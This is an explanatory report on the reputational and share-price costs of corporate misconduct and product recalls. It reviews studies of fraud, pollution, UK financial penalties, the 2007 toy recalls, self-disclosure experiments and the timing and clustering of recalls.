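The method gives its largest estimates for fraud. Karpoff and Lott (1993) studied companies that had defrauded private parties, such as their customers. They attributed over 90% of the companies' losses to lost reputation and only a small part to court penalties, according to *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999).

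Measuring the reputational loss from false accounts takes an extra step, because the accounts inflate the share price before anyone discovers them. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) give the example of a company with $100 of assets and a market value of one and a half times its assets. If managers overstate the assets by $10, the market value rises from $150 to $165. When the truth comes out, it falls by $15 even if investors forgive the managers completely. Karpoff and colleagues call this the readjustment effect and subtract it from the total loss, along with the fines and settlements.

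They collected all 585 cases of financial misrepresentation that American federal authorities brought against companies between 1978 and 2002. News of the misconduct took an average of 38% off a company's market value, counting every announcement in the case. For the 384 companies with enough data, the combined loss broke down as follows:

| Part of the loss | $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | 5.0 | 3.3% |
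| Settlements of shareholder lawsuits | 8.6 | 5.6% |
| Correction of the inflated price | 37.4 | 24.5% |
| Remainder, attributed to lost reputation | 101.5 | 66.6% |
| Total | 152.5 | 100% |

For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, shareholders lost that dollar plus 36 cents from legal penalties and $2.71 from lost reputation. Regulators fined only 47 of the 585 companies, so the fines alone badly understate the cost of being caught.

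A few very large companies dominate these totals. The average loss was nearly $400 million per company, but the median was $21 million. Many of the companies were also in serious trouble, and 190 of the 384 failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended. False accounts often hide a weak business. When investors discover the weakness, they may lower their forecasts of the company's growth by far more than the accounting correction implies, and the method counts that revision as lost reputation.

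Karpoff and colleagues reply that their conclusions held even when they made large changes to their assumptions about how investors value the corrected accounts. They also reply that the result does not depend on failing companies, because the share attributed to reputation was higher, at 73%, among the 194 companies that survived. However, they define reputation broadly, including the cost of new financial controls and the time managers spend on the investigation.

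Even if the fraud estimate is right, it applies poorly to an ordinary recall. Accounting fraud deceives investors, who set the share price and need honest accounts to value a company. A company that promptly recalls a faulty kettle has told investors about a manufacturing problem. The fraud estimate would be a closer guide if managers had known about the fault for two years and told shareholders that all was well.

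### Pollution

The results for pollution are very different. Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, an asset manager's summary of a study by Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), describes a sample of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Shares fell by an average of 1.69% over two days when the press first reported allegations, and by 1.58% when it first reported formal charges. Many recall studies find losses of about the same size.

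The legal penalties were large enough to account for the fall in share prices. In the cases where Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly had data on penalties, fines and damages averaged $13.2 million, and the cost of cleaning up or complying with the law averaged $93.6 million. Together these penalties came to 2.26% of the company's market value, while the shares had fallen by only 0.62%.

Investors' anticipation of the news is a likelier explanation for these numbers than the literal reading, that polluting improved a company's reputation. In some cases the first press report was of the settlement, and by then investors could have learned of the pollution from other sources. When Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly excluded these cases, they attributed about 20.5% of the loss to reputation, though that share was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The data are compatible with either no reputational loss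 or a modest one.

Researchers who repeated the analysis on more recent cases again found no significant reputational loss. Share prices fell less than in the earlier period. Average penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the value of the companies paying them.

Lott and colleagues had suggested a reason in their earlier paper on 283 of these violations. An electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer harms the people who fish downstream. They cannot take their business elsewhere, because they never bought anything from the company. Its customers could, but the plating they buy is as good as before.

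### British financial penalties

Comparing fraud with pollution tests that idea imperfectly because the two differ in many other ways. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) compared misconduct against customers and investors with misconduct against outsiders under a single regulatory system.

The British system of the time suited the residual method unusually well. The Financial Services Authority, Britain's financial regulator until 2013, normally disclosed nothing about an investigation until it had finished, then announced the misconduct, the fine and any compensation together. Investors almost never sued afterwards. The share price therefore reacted to nearly all the news at once, and the researchers knew exactly how much to subtract for the fine and compensation.

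Armour and colleagues began with 341 cases from 2001 to 2011, most of them brought by the regulator and a few by the London Stock Exchange. They kept those involving listed companies and discarded any in which the news had leaked, the amount of compensation was unknown or other news might have moved the share price. Of the 40 that remained, 26 involved harm to customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable mortgage products. The other 14 involved harm to outsiders, for example through weak checks against money laundering.

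| Average, as a percentage of market value | Harm to customers or investors | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Change in market value over three days | −2.62 | +0.24 |
| Fine | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Compensation | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Change attributed to reputation | −2.31 | +0.43 |

Companies that harmed outsiders paid larger fines relative to their size, but their shares did not fall. A VoxEU column on the study concludes that regulators should penalise harm to outsiders much more heavily because the stock market does not penalise it.

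The study's best-known finding is that reputational losses were about nine times the fines. Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was 1.41% of market value and the average fine was 0.15%. But companies also paid compensation averaging 0.12%, and the reputational loss was only about five times the fines and compensation combined.

The statistical evidence is weaker than these multiples suggest. The overall reputational loss has a *t*-statistic of −1.65. Armour and colleagues count this as significant because they test only for losses, but it falls short of the usual two-sided threshold of 1.96. A test based on the ranking of the returns, which is less sensitive to extreme cases, gives a clearer result. When they restored nearly all the cases they had discarded, bringing the sample to 80, the average fall after harm to customers or investors halved to 1.32%. There was still no fall after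 harm to outsiders.

The finding for outsiders is also imprecise because it rests on only 14 cases. The 95% range runs from a fall of roughly 2% to a rise of about 2.5%, so these data alone cannot rule out a moderate loss. The much larger pollution sample supports the same conclusion, which makes the finding more persuasive.

### Can only trading partners punish a company?

If companies lose reputation only when they harm the people they deal with, the obvious explanation is that customers can then buy elsewhere, lenders can charge more and suppliers can demand cash in advance. Other evidence on fraud fits this account. Karpoff and colleagues found larger reputational losses at companies that relied more on implicit contracts, which are promises that customers and suppliers take on trust because no court would enforce them. They also cite Murphy, Shrieves and Tibbs (2009), who traced reputational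 losses from other kinds of misconduct to lower earnings and a higher cost of capital in later years.

Armour and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that wronging customers is more profitable than wronging outsiders, so a company loses more income when it has to stop. Among the 26 cases of harm to customers or investors, reputational losses were almost the same for misconduct that clearly raised profits, such as misleading advertisements, and misconduct that didn't, such as failing to protect customers' data. This counts against the rival explanation, though 26 cases are too few to rule it out.

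Lott and colleagues list several ways in which pollution that harms outsiders could still damage a company's business. Customers might boycott the company, and a town might refuse to host the next waste incinerator. Customers might also suspect that a company that falsifies its pollution records falsifies its quality tests too, which would give even people the pollution never touched a selfish reason to leave.

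Harm to customers does not always drive other customers away. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), cited by Freedman and colleagues, found that airline crashes had little or no effect on demand for tickets. Passengers may have seen a crash as bad luck rather than a sign that the airline's next flight was more dangerous.

A company loses business when the news makes its trading partners expect worse treatment or a worse product in future. Harm to customers usually gives those partners clearer reason to expect this than harm to strangers does. The difference could be large for AI developers, because an AI system can harm people who have never used it.

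### What parents bought after the 2007 toy recalls

Sales records show directly when customers buy less. In 2007 American regulators announced 82 toy recalls, up from 38 the year before. About half were for lead, usually in paint, and 95% involved toys made in China. Freedman and colleagues used purchases by a large panel of consumers to estimate monthly sales of infant and preschool toys from 2005 to 2007.

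The researchers could not measure the effect on the recalled toys, because shops had taken those off the shelves or had stopped selling them earlier. Instead, they measured whether parents avoided other toys. They focused on October to December, since about half of all toy sales happen around Christmas and a parent alarmed in August might not have planned to buy anything until December.

Toy sales fell across the whole market, including at companies that had recalled nothing. The number of toys sold in the 2007 Christmas season was 13% lower than in 2006, or 25% lower after adjusting for sales at the start of each year. When a manufacturer had recalled a toy of a particular type, its sales of that type fell by about a further 30%, although this estimate is significant only at the 10% level.

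Companies with recalls did better in their unaffected types of toy than companies with no recalls, so parents were not avoiding everything those companies made. Mattel had twelve recalls that year, and its adjusted Christmas sales fell by 18%, less than the market's 25%. It sold many kinds of toy, so parents who avoided its painted figures could still buy something else from it. RC2, which made Thomas the Tank Engine trains, had far fewer other products, and its sales fell by more than the market's.

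Buyers sometimes responded more to a toy's brand than to its manufacturer. After RC2 recalled Thomas trains and buildings, its adjusted sales of Thomas vehicles fell by 58.5%. Sales of Thomas vehicles made by other companies fell by 42.9%, about twice the decline in other companies' toys without the Thomas name. Those companies had recalled none of their Thomas toys, but most toys sold under that name were trains or railway accessories, and parents could easily have confused them with the recalled ones.

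Sales of Dora the Explorer toys followed a different pattern. Mattel's sales of Dora figures and playsets fell by 53% after it recalled some of them, but sales of other Dora toys rose slightly at Mattel and by more than 40% at other companies. A Dora umbrella looks very different from a painted Dora figure, so parents had less reason to suspect it and could still give a child a toy with the same character.

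When a recall produced more than 100 newspaper articles within a month, the manufacturer's sales of that type of toy fell by about 35%. Recalls with fewer than ten articles had no detectable effect. But all the heavily covered recalls were Mattel's, so the effect of publicity is hard to separate from anything else unusual about Mattel.

The 25% fall is weaker evidence of fear than the differences between types of toy, because the American economy was weakening in late 2007 and a weak Christmas would have reduced toy sales anyway. Freedman and colleagues point out that book sales held steady and video game sales rose, which suggests that shoppers had not stopped spending. But a government survey found that household spending on toys, games and craft materials had also risen. Parents may have bought fewer but more expensive toys, or switched to games and crafts, which the survey includes in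 the same category.

### When sales and share prices disagree

The toy recalls also show that announcement returns can miss large losses in sales. For 13 recalls by listed toy makers in 2007, Freedman and colleagues found an average loss of only 0.09% over two days and 0.37% over three, neither statistically significant. A researcher using the residual method would have subtracted refunds and discarded stock from these losses and found little or no reputational loss. Yet parents bought far fewer toys of the recalled types that Christmas.

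Over a longer period, the shares did fall. Between late May and the end of December, an index of toy makers with recalls lost 25.6%, while toy makers without recalls lost 7.6%. Freedman and colleagues interpret this as a gradual response to a problem that affected the whole industry. Investors learned over time, rather than on a single day, that American parents distrusted painted toys. The slow decline could also reflect other bad news, such as RC2's disappointing earnings report in August.

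Comparing the two kinds of evidence also requires an assumption about how long customers stay away. Suppose the kettle maker earned $40 million a year from kettles and lost 30% of that, or $12 million a year, after its recall. The loss would have to continue for more than eight years to account for the $100 million residual, and longer if investors value distant profits less than immediate ones. If customers came back after one year, most of the residual would have to come from something else. The toy data cover a single Christmas, so they show that buyers reacted strongly but not whether they stayed away.

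Car buyers also tend to avoid a type of product rather than a company. Freedman and colleagues cite studies from the early 1980s by Crafton, Hoffer and Reilly, which found that recalls reduced demand for the recalled model and for cars of similar size from other makers, but not for the recalling company's other cars.

A company may also have to spend money to win customers back, and this can't be seen from sales figures alone. Van Heerde, Helsen and Dekimpe (2007) studied one such case in *The Impact of a Product-Harm Crisis on Marketing Effectiveness*. In 1996 Kraft withdrew its peanut butter brands in Australia after a salmonella outbreak, and later brought them back. Van Heerde and colleagues compared the brands' sales and buyers' responses to prices and advertising before and after the crisis. The brands' underlying sales had fallen, and Kraft's marketing had become less effective. Its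 brands were also more vulnerable to rivals' marketing, and its own marketing took fewer customers from those rivals.

If sales return to normal only because the company has spent heavily on advertising and discounts, sales figures will understate the cost of the crisis to shareholders. One food brand's experience is not enough to establish how common this is, but it is a reason to treat sales as a partial measure. The residual can overstate the damage to reputation by including losses from lawsuits and discontinued products.

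### Experiments on revealing one's own fault

Researchers cannot easily tell from share prices or sales whether a company keeps more trust by revealing a fault itself, because companies that own up may differ in many ways from companies that newspapers expose, and their faults may be less serious. Experimenters can keep the fault the same and change only who reveals it. Psychologists call the tactic of revealing damaging facts before an opponent does "stealing thunder".

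The idea of disclosing bad news first comes from the courtroom. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, gave mock jurors accounts of a trial. Some jurors heard a damaging fact from the side it harmed, some from the opposing side and others not at all. In both a criminal and a civil case, the fact did less damage when the side it harmed brought it up first. The jurors' answers suggested that candour had made that side more credible.

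In *Stealing Thunder*, Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) applied the design to companies. Participants read about a company crisis disclosed either by the company or by someone else. They rated the company as more credible when it had disclosed the problem itself, and those who found it more credible judged the crisis to be less severe. In three further experiments, reported in *Softening the Blow*, Fennis and Stroebe (2014) found that self-disclosure improved trust in the company and influenced participants' consumer choices. Companies that started with a poor reputation benefited most.

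The advantage of disclosing bad news first can disappear if people see the disclosure as a tactic. In a later mock-trial experiment, Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) found that stealing thunder stopped working when the opposing lawyer pointed out the tactic to jurors. A company that admits a problem the day before a newspaper publishes the story may lose the advantage for the same reason.

These experiments are good evidence that the source of bad news affects how people judge a company, but much weaker evidence about money, because a credibility score on a questionnaire can't be converted into sales or share value. Participants usually answer a few minutes after reading about the company, whereas a parent buying a Christmas present may have seen a headline about lead paint four months earlier. Experimenters also make sure that participants read who disclosed the fault, but toy buyers apparently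 took no notice of recalls that the newspapers barely covered, and some may not have known which company had made the toy.

The typical design also leaves out the possibility that nobody ever finds out, which is what tempts companies to stay silent. Suppose that disclosing the fault would cost the kettle maker $200 million and that exposure by a newspaper would cost it $300 million. On cost alone, disclosure is the better choice only if the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. An experiment that compares self-disclosure with exposure can help show whether exposure costs more, but it doesn't estimate how likely exposure is.

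## Whether early recalls cost less than late ones

In experiments, people trusted a company more when it disclosed a problem itself, but studies of share prices after real recalls have had mixed results on whether investors reward early action. The best evidence that they do comes from medical devices, where longer delays were associated with larger share-price losses when the defect was serious. The evidence that investors prefer voluntary recalls to forced ones is much weaker. Share-price studies also cannot measure what a company gains by hiding a defect that nobody else ever discovers.

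Researchers and managers often treat these comparisons as the same. Suppose the kettle maker finds in January that its kettles can catch fire and recalls them in June, before any customer has complained. Its recall is voluntary but five months late. If a competitor first hears of a similar fault from the regulator and recalls its kettles the next day, that recall is forced but prompt. A company that says nothing and is never found out does not appear in the recall data.

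Voluntary recalls can be slow. Hora, Bapuji and Roth (2011) measured how long after a toy's first sale American toy companies took to recall it as unsafe; strategy+business' *Shortening the Time Line for a Recall* summarises the study. Bernon and colleagues cite it as finding that proactive recalls took longer. One likely reason is that a toy that has hurt nobody can stay on sale for years before its maker notices the fault.

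### Recalls before and after complaints

In *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009) compared 24 proactive and 65 passive recalls of American consumer products between 1996 and 2007. They counted a recall as proactive if the company acted before anyone had reported an incident and before the Consumer Product Safety Commission required it to. On the day of the announcement, shares fell by 0.6% after proactive recalls and rose by an insignificant 0.38% after passive ones. Chen and colleagues concluded that investors took a proactive recall as a sign that the company expected large losses.

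*The financial impact of product recall announcements in China* (Zhao, Li and Flynn, 2013) cites those figures in its review of earlier work, but its own study found the opposite. Using a similar definition, it examined 42 recalls between 2002 and early 2011 by companies listed in China. On the day after the announcement, shares fell by an average of 0.45 times their own normal daily movement for the 19 proactive recalls and 1.10 times for the 23 passive ones. The difference was significant only at the 10% level.

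The Chinese comparison of proactive and passive recalls is almost entirely a comparison of cars with other products. Every recall outside the car industry was passive, so 19 of the 20 car recalls must have been proactive. The eleven drug recalls, though passive, had an average fall of 0.62 times a normal day's movement, close to the 0.52 for cars. The six food recalls, which included milk tainted with the industrial chemical melamine, averaged 1.87. Without food, the average for passive recalls drops from 1.10 to 0.83. Chinese investors may have approved of companies that acted early, but they may equally have been more alarmed by tainted milk than by faulty cars.

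Bernon and colleagues studied a much larger sample, drawn from several industries and countries. They classed 98 recalls as proactive and 136 as passive, and left 62 unclassified. The average loss over three days was 1.1% after proactive recalls and 2.5% after passive ones, but returns varied so much that the 95% range for the difference runs from 3.4 percentage points in favour of proactive recalls to 0.6 points against them. Bernon and colleagues still advise companies to be proactive, although their test did not confirm that this reduces losses.

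Differences in how dangerous the products were could also explain the gap. In the same study, the average loss was 6.7% for the 46 recalls of products that could kill or severely injure someone, and about 0.7% for recalls in the two milder classes. If the share of these very dangerous products was 23 percentage points higher among passive recalls than among proactive ones, that alone would produce the whole 1.4-point difference.

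Older studies also conflict on whether it matters who ordered the recall. According to Zhao and colleagues, Davidson and Worrell (1992) found larger losses when the government ordered a recall, while Rupp (2001) found no such difference. Overall, the evidence does not show that investors treat voluntary recalls better or worse than government-ordered ones in the first few days.

Investors have usually had more warning of a passive recall, which could explain Chen and colleagues' result even if there is no penalty for acting early. If a passive recall costs 1.5% of a company's value but investors already thought it 80% likely, the shares fall by only 0.3% on the day it is announced. A proactive recall that costs 0.6% and surprises investors then looks twice as expensive, although it costs less than half as much.

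### What happens over a longer period

A longer window could pick up losses that investors recognise before or after the announcement. Liu, Shankar and Yun (2017), in *Crisis Management Strategies and the Long-term Effects of Product Recalls*, tried this with 280 car recalls from 2005 to 2015. They measured short-term abnormal returns in the usual way and long-term returns with the calendar-time portfolio method.

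For a calendar-time portfolio, the researcher pretends to buy shares in every company that has had a recall in, say, the past twelve months. Each month the researcher adds companies with new recalls, drops those whose twelve months are up, and records the return on the whole portfolio. The last step is to fit a line to these monthly returns:

portfolio return − safe interest rate = α + β × (market return − safe interest rate)

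Researchers usually add terms for the typical returns of small companies and of companies with low valuations. The constant α is the average monthly abnormal return. An α of −0.2% would mean companies lost about 2.4% over the year after a recall, beyond what the market explains. To compare voluntary with forced recalls, a researcher can build a portfolio for each and subtract one α from the other.

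The portfolio method handles overlapping recalls well. If five carmakers announce recalls in the same bad month for car shares, an ordinary long-window study counts that month five times, while the portfolio counts it once. But the method's estimates are imprecise. If the portfolio's monthly return has a standard deviation of 3% after allowing for the market, ten years of data give a standard error of 0.27 percentage points a month, or 3.3 points over a year. A researcher could not reliably detect a yearly loss much smaller than 6%, let alone one of 1% or 2%, the typical size of announcement losses.

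Liu and colleagues found that the damage from large recalls lingered. According to a summary by Texas A&M University (2017), carmakers that started the recall voluntarily or tried to put things right afterwards suffered less damage in the long term but more in the short term. *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*, a summary by the Marketing Science Institute, concludes that companies should "do the right thing".

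The two results need not conflict. Suppose the kettle maker's shares fall 3% after a voluntary recall, then regain 2 points over the next year as it becomes clear that the repairs are cheap. After a forced recall, they fall only 1% on the day, because investors expected it, then another 3 points over the year as lawsuits arrive. A study of announcement days would find the forced recall less costly by 2 points, while a study of the whole year would find the voluntary one less costly by 3.

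If this happened regularly, though, investors ought to learn to expect voluntary recalls to turn out well and stop marking the shares down so far. A lasting pattern would mean that investors keep making the same mistake, which contradicts the assumption behind event studies that share prices reflect news at once.

Another possibility is that carmakers that recall voluntarily are better managed, and their shares would have done well over the following year anyway. A long window gives this difference more time to affect returns. The car industry also has few large companies, so one carmaker may have both a voluntary and a forced recall in the same year, and its later returns would then count toward both groups. The years 2005 to 2015 include the financial crisis and the scandals at Toyota and General Motors, any of which could affect long-term returns in a sample of this size. Liu and colleagues'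 finding is a reason not to trust the short-term penalty for voluntary recalls, but weak evidence of how much such recalls are worth.

### Why fast action can look expensive

Companies do not choose at random which defects to deal with quickly, which creates what economists call a selection problem. If companies act quickly mainly when a defect is serious, quick recalls will be followed by large losses because the defects were worse.

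Suppose researchers collect 200 recalls, 100 for grave defects and 100 for minor ones. Acting quickly cuts the loss from 5% of the company's value to 4% for a grave defect, and from 1% to 0.5% for a minor one. Companies act quickly on 80 of the grave defects but only 20 of the minor ones.

| | Quick recalls | Slow recalls |
|---|---|---|
| Grave defects | 80 recalls, average loss 4.0% | 20 recalls, average loss 5.0% |
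| Minor defects | 20 recalls, average loss 0.5% | 80 recalls, average loss 1.0% |
| All defects | 100 recalls, average loss 3.3% | 100 recalls, average loss 1.8% |

Acting quickly saved every company money, an average of 0.75 points across the 200 recalls. Quick recalls nevertheless appear to cost 1.5 points more than late ones when grave and minor defects are grouped together. A researcher would find the saving by comparing recalls for similarly serious defects.

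Selection can also exaggerate the benefit of speed. Suppose companies delay grave recalls because they dread them, so their quick recalls cover only 20 grave defects and 80 minor ones. The average loss is then 1.2% for quick recalls and 4.2% for slow ones. Acting quickly appears to reduce the loss by 3 percentage points, four times the true figure.

This second pattern may be more realistic for cars. In *Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?*, Eilert and colleagues (2017) found that carmakers took longer to recall vehicles when the problem was more severe. A researcher who ignored severity would then blame delay for losses that the defect caused.

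Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing recalls in the same hazard class, but managers usually know more about the danger than the class indicates. Two companies may both recall products because of a fire risk, but only one may have test results showing that thousands of its kettles will burn. If that company acts faster because of those results, its loss will still seem to result from acting fast.

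### The same problem in profit warnings

Research on profit warnings shows how much correcting for what managers know can matter. A company that expects poor results can warn investors in advance or wait until it publishes its accounts. Kasznik and Lev (1995), in *To Warn or Not to Warn*, studied companies whose earnings were about to surprise investors by a large amount. Half kept silent beforehand, and fewer than a tenth published a numerical forecast of earnings or sales. Companies with bad surprises were more likely to say something, and they gave numerical warnings more often when the disappointment was larger.

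Investors seemed to punish companies for honesty. Among companies with large disappointments, those that warned lost significantly more in total than those that stayed silent, according to the summary in *Earnings Guidance and Beating Analysts Forecasts* (Rees and Twedt, 2010).

Tucker (2007), in *Is Openness Penalized?*, suspected that the companies that warned had more bad news than those that stayed silent. For example, a company with poor quarterly profits may also have lost a major customer, and be more likely to warn for that reason. Comparing it with a silent company whose profits were equally poor would then overstate the effect of warning. If the first company's shares fell 15% and the silent company's fell 10%, but the lost customer accounted for 5 percentage points of the larger fall, the warning itself had no effect on the share price.

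Researchers can't observe this other bad news directly, so Tucker inferred it with a selection model devised by the economist James Heckman. The first step is to estimate how likely each company was to warn, given what outsiders knew about it. If a company warned although its known characteristics made that unlikely, it probably had some further reason, such as bad news that investors had not yet heard. The second step adds a correction for this hidden news to the comparison of returns:

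return = a + b × (1 if the company warned, 0 if not) + c × correction for hidden news + other known factors

Here *b* is the effect of the warning itself. Without the correction term, *b* would also include the effect of the hidden news. Tucker found that companies that warned had more bad news of other kinds, on average, than companies that kept quiet. After she corrected for this, investors no longer penalised the companies that warned relative to those that didn't.

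The correction works best when the researcher can find something that affects whether a company warns but has no direct effect on the share price. Such factors are rare, and without one the result depends heavily on assumptions about how the hidden news is distributed. The dissertation *Earnings warnings* also found that selection made warnings look more harmful than they were, but it still found a penalty for warning of bad news after the correction. The direction of the bias is therefore better established than its size.

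Profit warnings are a good comparison for an inevitable recall, because a company has to publish its results by a known date, so staying silent delays the bad news by only a few weeks. They are a much weaker comparison for defects that might never become public.

### Delay after the company knows

Researchers can often tell how long a company waited to recall a medical device, because the FDA requires the manufacturer to report when it became aware of the problem. In *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties*, Darby, Ketchen and colleagues (2023) studied 2,144 device recalls by 50 listed companies between 2002 and 2015. They found that the longer a company had waited, the more its shares fell when it announced the recall.

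Mukherjee, a co-author, told the University of Illinois news bureau that waiting an extra three weeks nearly doubled the loss in company value on average. The effect was strongest for severe defects and not significant for minor ones. The estimate can't be extended to long delays, since a 1% loss that doubled every three weeks would reach 100% within five months.

This is better evidence than a comparison of proactive with passive recalls, because it measures how long each company waited after it knew. Darby and colleagues also checked the result by matching recalls that were similar in other respects. But some defects take a long time to investigate because they are complicated, and these may also be more expensive to repair. Manufacturers also supply the awareness dates themselves, so a company that wants to look prompt has a reason to report a later date.

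Eilert and colleagues likewise found that carmakers' share prices fell more when they delayed a recall. But carmakers also delayed longest over the most severe problems, so the result depends on how fully the researchers could adjust for severity. In the device data, the penalty for delay was concentrated among severe defects, so differences in severity class don't fully explain why slow companies lost more. Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that delay is costly when the defect is serious, but neither offers much evidence that hurrying to recall a product with a minor defect protects the share price.

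| Study | Recalls | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 89 US consumer products | Recalls before reported incidents with later ones | Larger immediate loss for proactive recalls |
| Zhao and colleagues | 42 in China | Recalls before complaints or official orders with later ones | Larger immediate loss for passive recalls, at the 10% level |
| Bernon and colleagues | 296 worldwide | Recalls before reported incidents with later ones | No significant difference |
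| Liu and colleagues | 280 cars | Voluntary starts with others | Voluntary starts better in the long term, worse in the short term |
| Eilert and colleagues | Cars | Longer with shorter delays | Larger loss after longer delays |
| Darby and colleagues | 2,144 medical devices | Days from awareness to recall | Larger loss after longer delays, mainly for severe defects |

Companies delay recalls even though waiting may cost them more. Darby and colleagues found that companies waited longer when the chief executive owned more of the company. According to Mukherjee, a 2% increase in the chief executive's stake was associated with a 26-day delay. Chief executives with larger stakes had more to lose personally if the share price fell. They may have misjudged how investors would react, or hoped never to have to announce a recall.

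A company can also profit from continued sales while it delays a recall. *Before It's Too Late*, which combines a model of the recall decision with data on cars, concludes that a manufacturer is more likely to consider delay if it notices the defect early and if media coverage would hurt sales badly. A company that has just launched a product has most of its sales still to come. The profit it makes during the delay will not show up as a gain on the day of the recall, so an event study may overstate what the delay cost shareholders overall.

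*Recall Campaign Timing* (Kumar, Steven and Guntuka, 2025) measured how long carmakers took, after reporting a defect to the regulator, to tell owners that a repair was ready. In car recalls from 2010 to 2015, companies did worse when this took longer. A carmaker that announces a recall before it has the spare parts may therefore lose some of the benefit of being early.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

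A company may also delay a recall to avoid being the only one in the news. On 21 August 2017 Ford recalled vehicles with leaky fuel tank valves, and within days Honda recalled fuel tanks and Chrysler recalled oil hoses. *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021) takes this example from *Hiding in the Herd* (Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues, 2022), a study of 3,117 American car recalls between 1966 and 2013. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 73% of the recalls came in clusters. On average, a cluster began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days and included 7.6 recalls after the first.

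Some recalls will fall close together by chance, since 3,117 in 48 years is one every five or six days. To find out whether one recall made others more likely, Mukherjee and colleagues used a Hawkes process, a model first developed for events that set off further events:

recall rate = background rate + extra rate triggered by rivals' recent recalls

The model adds a triggered rate of recalls to a background rate. The triggered rate jumps when a rival announces a recall, then fades day by day. The model uses the two rates to estimate the probability that a recall is a response to a rival's. If the background rate on a certain day is 0.02 and the triggered rate is 0.06, that probability is 75%. Any single rival had a modest influence. In a separate check, a rival's recall raised the chance of another recall by 7.7% five days later, and by less on other days.

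In about 70% of the clusters, no follower recalled the same component as the first company, according to the study's *Online Appendix*, so a shared faulty part does not explain most clusters. Something else, such as a burst of activity by the regulator, could still have prompted several carmakers at once. Mukherjee and colleagues controlled for the quarter of the year, but that would not account for a burst lasting only a few weeks.

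Investors penalised the first company more. From the day before the announcement to five days after it, shares lost an average of 0.89% after a leading recall and 0.22% after a following one. But larger companies were more likely to go first, and leading recalls tended to be larger. After Mukherjee and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the gap shrank from 0.67 percentage points to between 0.11 and 0.15. That is half to two-thirds of the followers' average loss, in line with the study's main finding that the penalty was up to 67% larger for leaders. A gap of 0.15 points is worth $45 million for a carmaker valued at $30 billion, the sample average.

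The advantage of following the first recall did not last. Even without the adjustment, the gap was no longer significant over a window ending on day 20, and by day 30 both groups had recovered nearly all their losses. The advantage also shrank the longer a company waited after the first recall.

The exact figures are also doubtful because the returns, as printed, seem to vary far less than share prices normally do. The appendix gives the seven-day returns a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points and a minimum of −1.21%. A carmaker's shares with a daily standard deviation of 1.9%, as in Bromiley and Marcus's data, would have a seven-day figure of about 5 points. With that much variation, the unadjusted gap of 0.67 points would be only just significant, and a gap of 0.15 points would be impossible to detect in a sample of this size. The returns may be in different units or may have been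 smoothed.

If the penalty is real, it gives companies a reason to wait. Mukherjee and colleagues show this with a model of two companies that both have a defective product. In each period a company either recalls the product or keeps selling it and bears the cost of doing so, such as injury claims. Once one company has announced, the other should follow immediately, because the protection of being second fades. Until then, and if the penalties stay the same from one period to the next, a company gains by waiting as long as:

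cost of waiting one more period < chance that the rival recalls × (penalty for leading − penalty for following)

Suppose recalling first would cost the kettle maker $200 million, recalling second would cost it $160 million, and there is a 30% chance that its rival will announce a recall this month. Waiting is worth 0.3 × $40 million = $12 million. On financial grounds alone, the company should wait if it expects another month of fires to cost it less than that. This calculation counts burned customers only as a source of legal claims.

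Kumar and colleagues also found that delaying behind competitors helped a company, with diminishing returns, but that going first had advantages for sales, so customers and investors may prefer different timing. Darby and colleagues' results suggest that waiting is rarely worthwhile when the defect is serious. If their figures carried over to cars, three extra weeks would nearly double the loss, which would outweigh a saving of 0.15 points unless the original loss was very small.

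Part of the followers' advantage may also come from when their losses are measured. When the first kettle maker announces that its kettles catch fire, investors may mark down other kettle makers' shares on the same day. A company that announces its own recall a week later then seems to lose little, because much of its loss came before the announcement. In the car data, followers that recalled an unrelated component had a similar advantage, so investors expecting the same defect can't be the whole explanation. But investors could also have marked down every carmaker because they expected closer scrutiny from regulators or the press.

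In *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011) modelled how managers come to release bad news in clusters. Investors in the model do not know whether a manager has learned anything, so they cannot tell whether a silent manager has no news or bad news. Managers' pay depends on the share price, and those with bad news stay silent for as long as silence is worth more to them than disclosure.

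A company's share price can rise when it reveals an expensive defect, if investors had expected a larger loss. Suppose investors value a kettle maker that has reported no defect at $30 million less than one they know to be safe. A manager who knows of a defect that would cost $200 million says nothing. Then a rival recalls kettles with the same heating element, and investors now value every kettle maker that has reported no defect at $250 million less than a safe one. Revealing the $200 million defect would now raise the company's value by $50 million, and an event study of the announcement would show that rise even though the cost of the defect had not changed.

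Disclosure is also irreversible, so even a manager with fairly good news may wait in case public news raises the share price further. As Acharya explains, this can lead companies to disclose nothing before an expected public announcement. Good public news slows disclosure and bad news speeds it up, so only bad news comes in clusters. The model fits the timing of profit warnings, which companies in the same industry tend to issue together when market conditions are poor. It was not built to explain car recalls, but it shows how several companies can recall late without any agreement, because each is protecting its own share price.

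### Defects that nobody else discovers

Managers who delay may be hoping to avoid a recall altogether. In a study of advertising before car recalls, Gao, Xie and colleagues point out that companies often anticipate a recall months or years before announcing it. In that time, some managers will decide that the problem is not serious or that nobody will notice it. If they are right, no recall happens, so studies of recalls don't include their cases.

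Suppose again that exposure costs a kettle maker $300 million and prompt disclosure costs it $200 million. Ten companies hide the same defect, and newspapers expose four of them. A researcher who compares recalls will correctly find that late ones cost $100 million more than early ones. But the ten companies that hid the defect lost an average of $120 million each, so hiding it cost their shareholders less than prompt disclosure would have.

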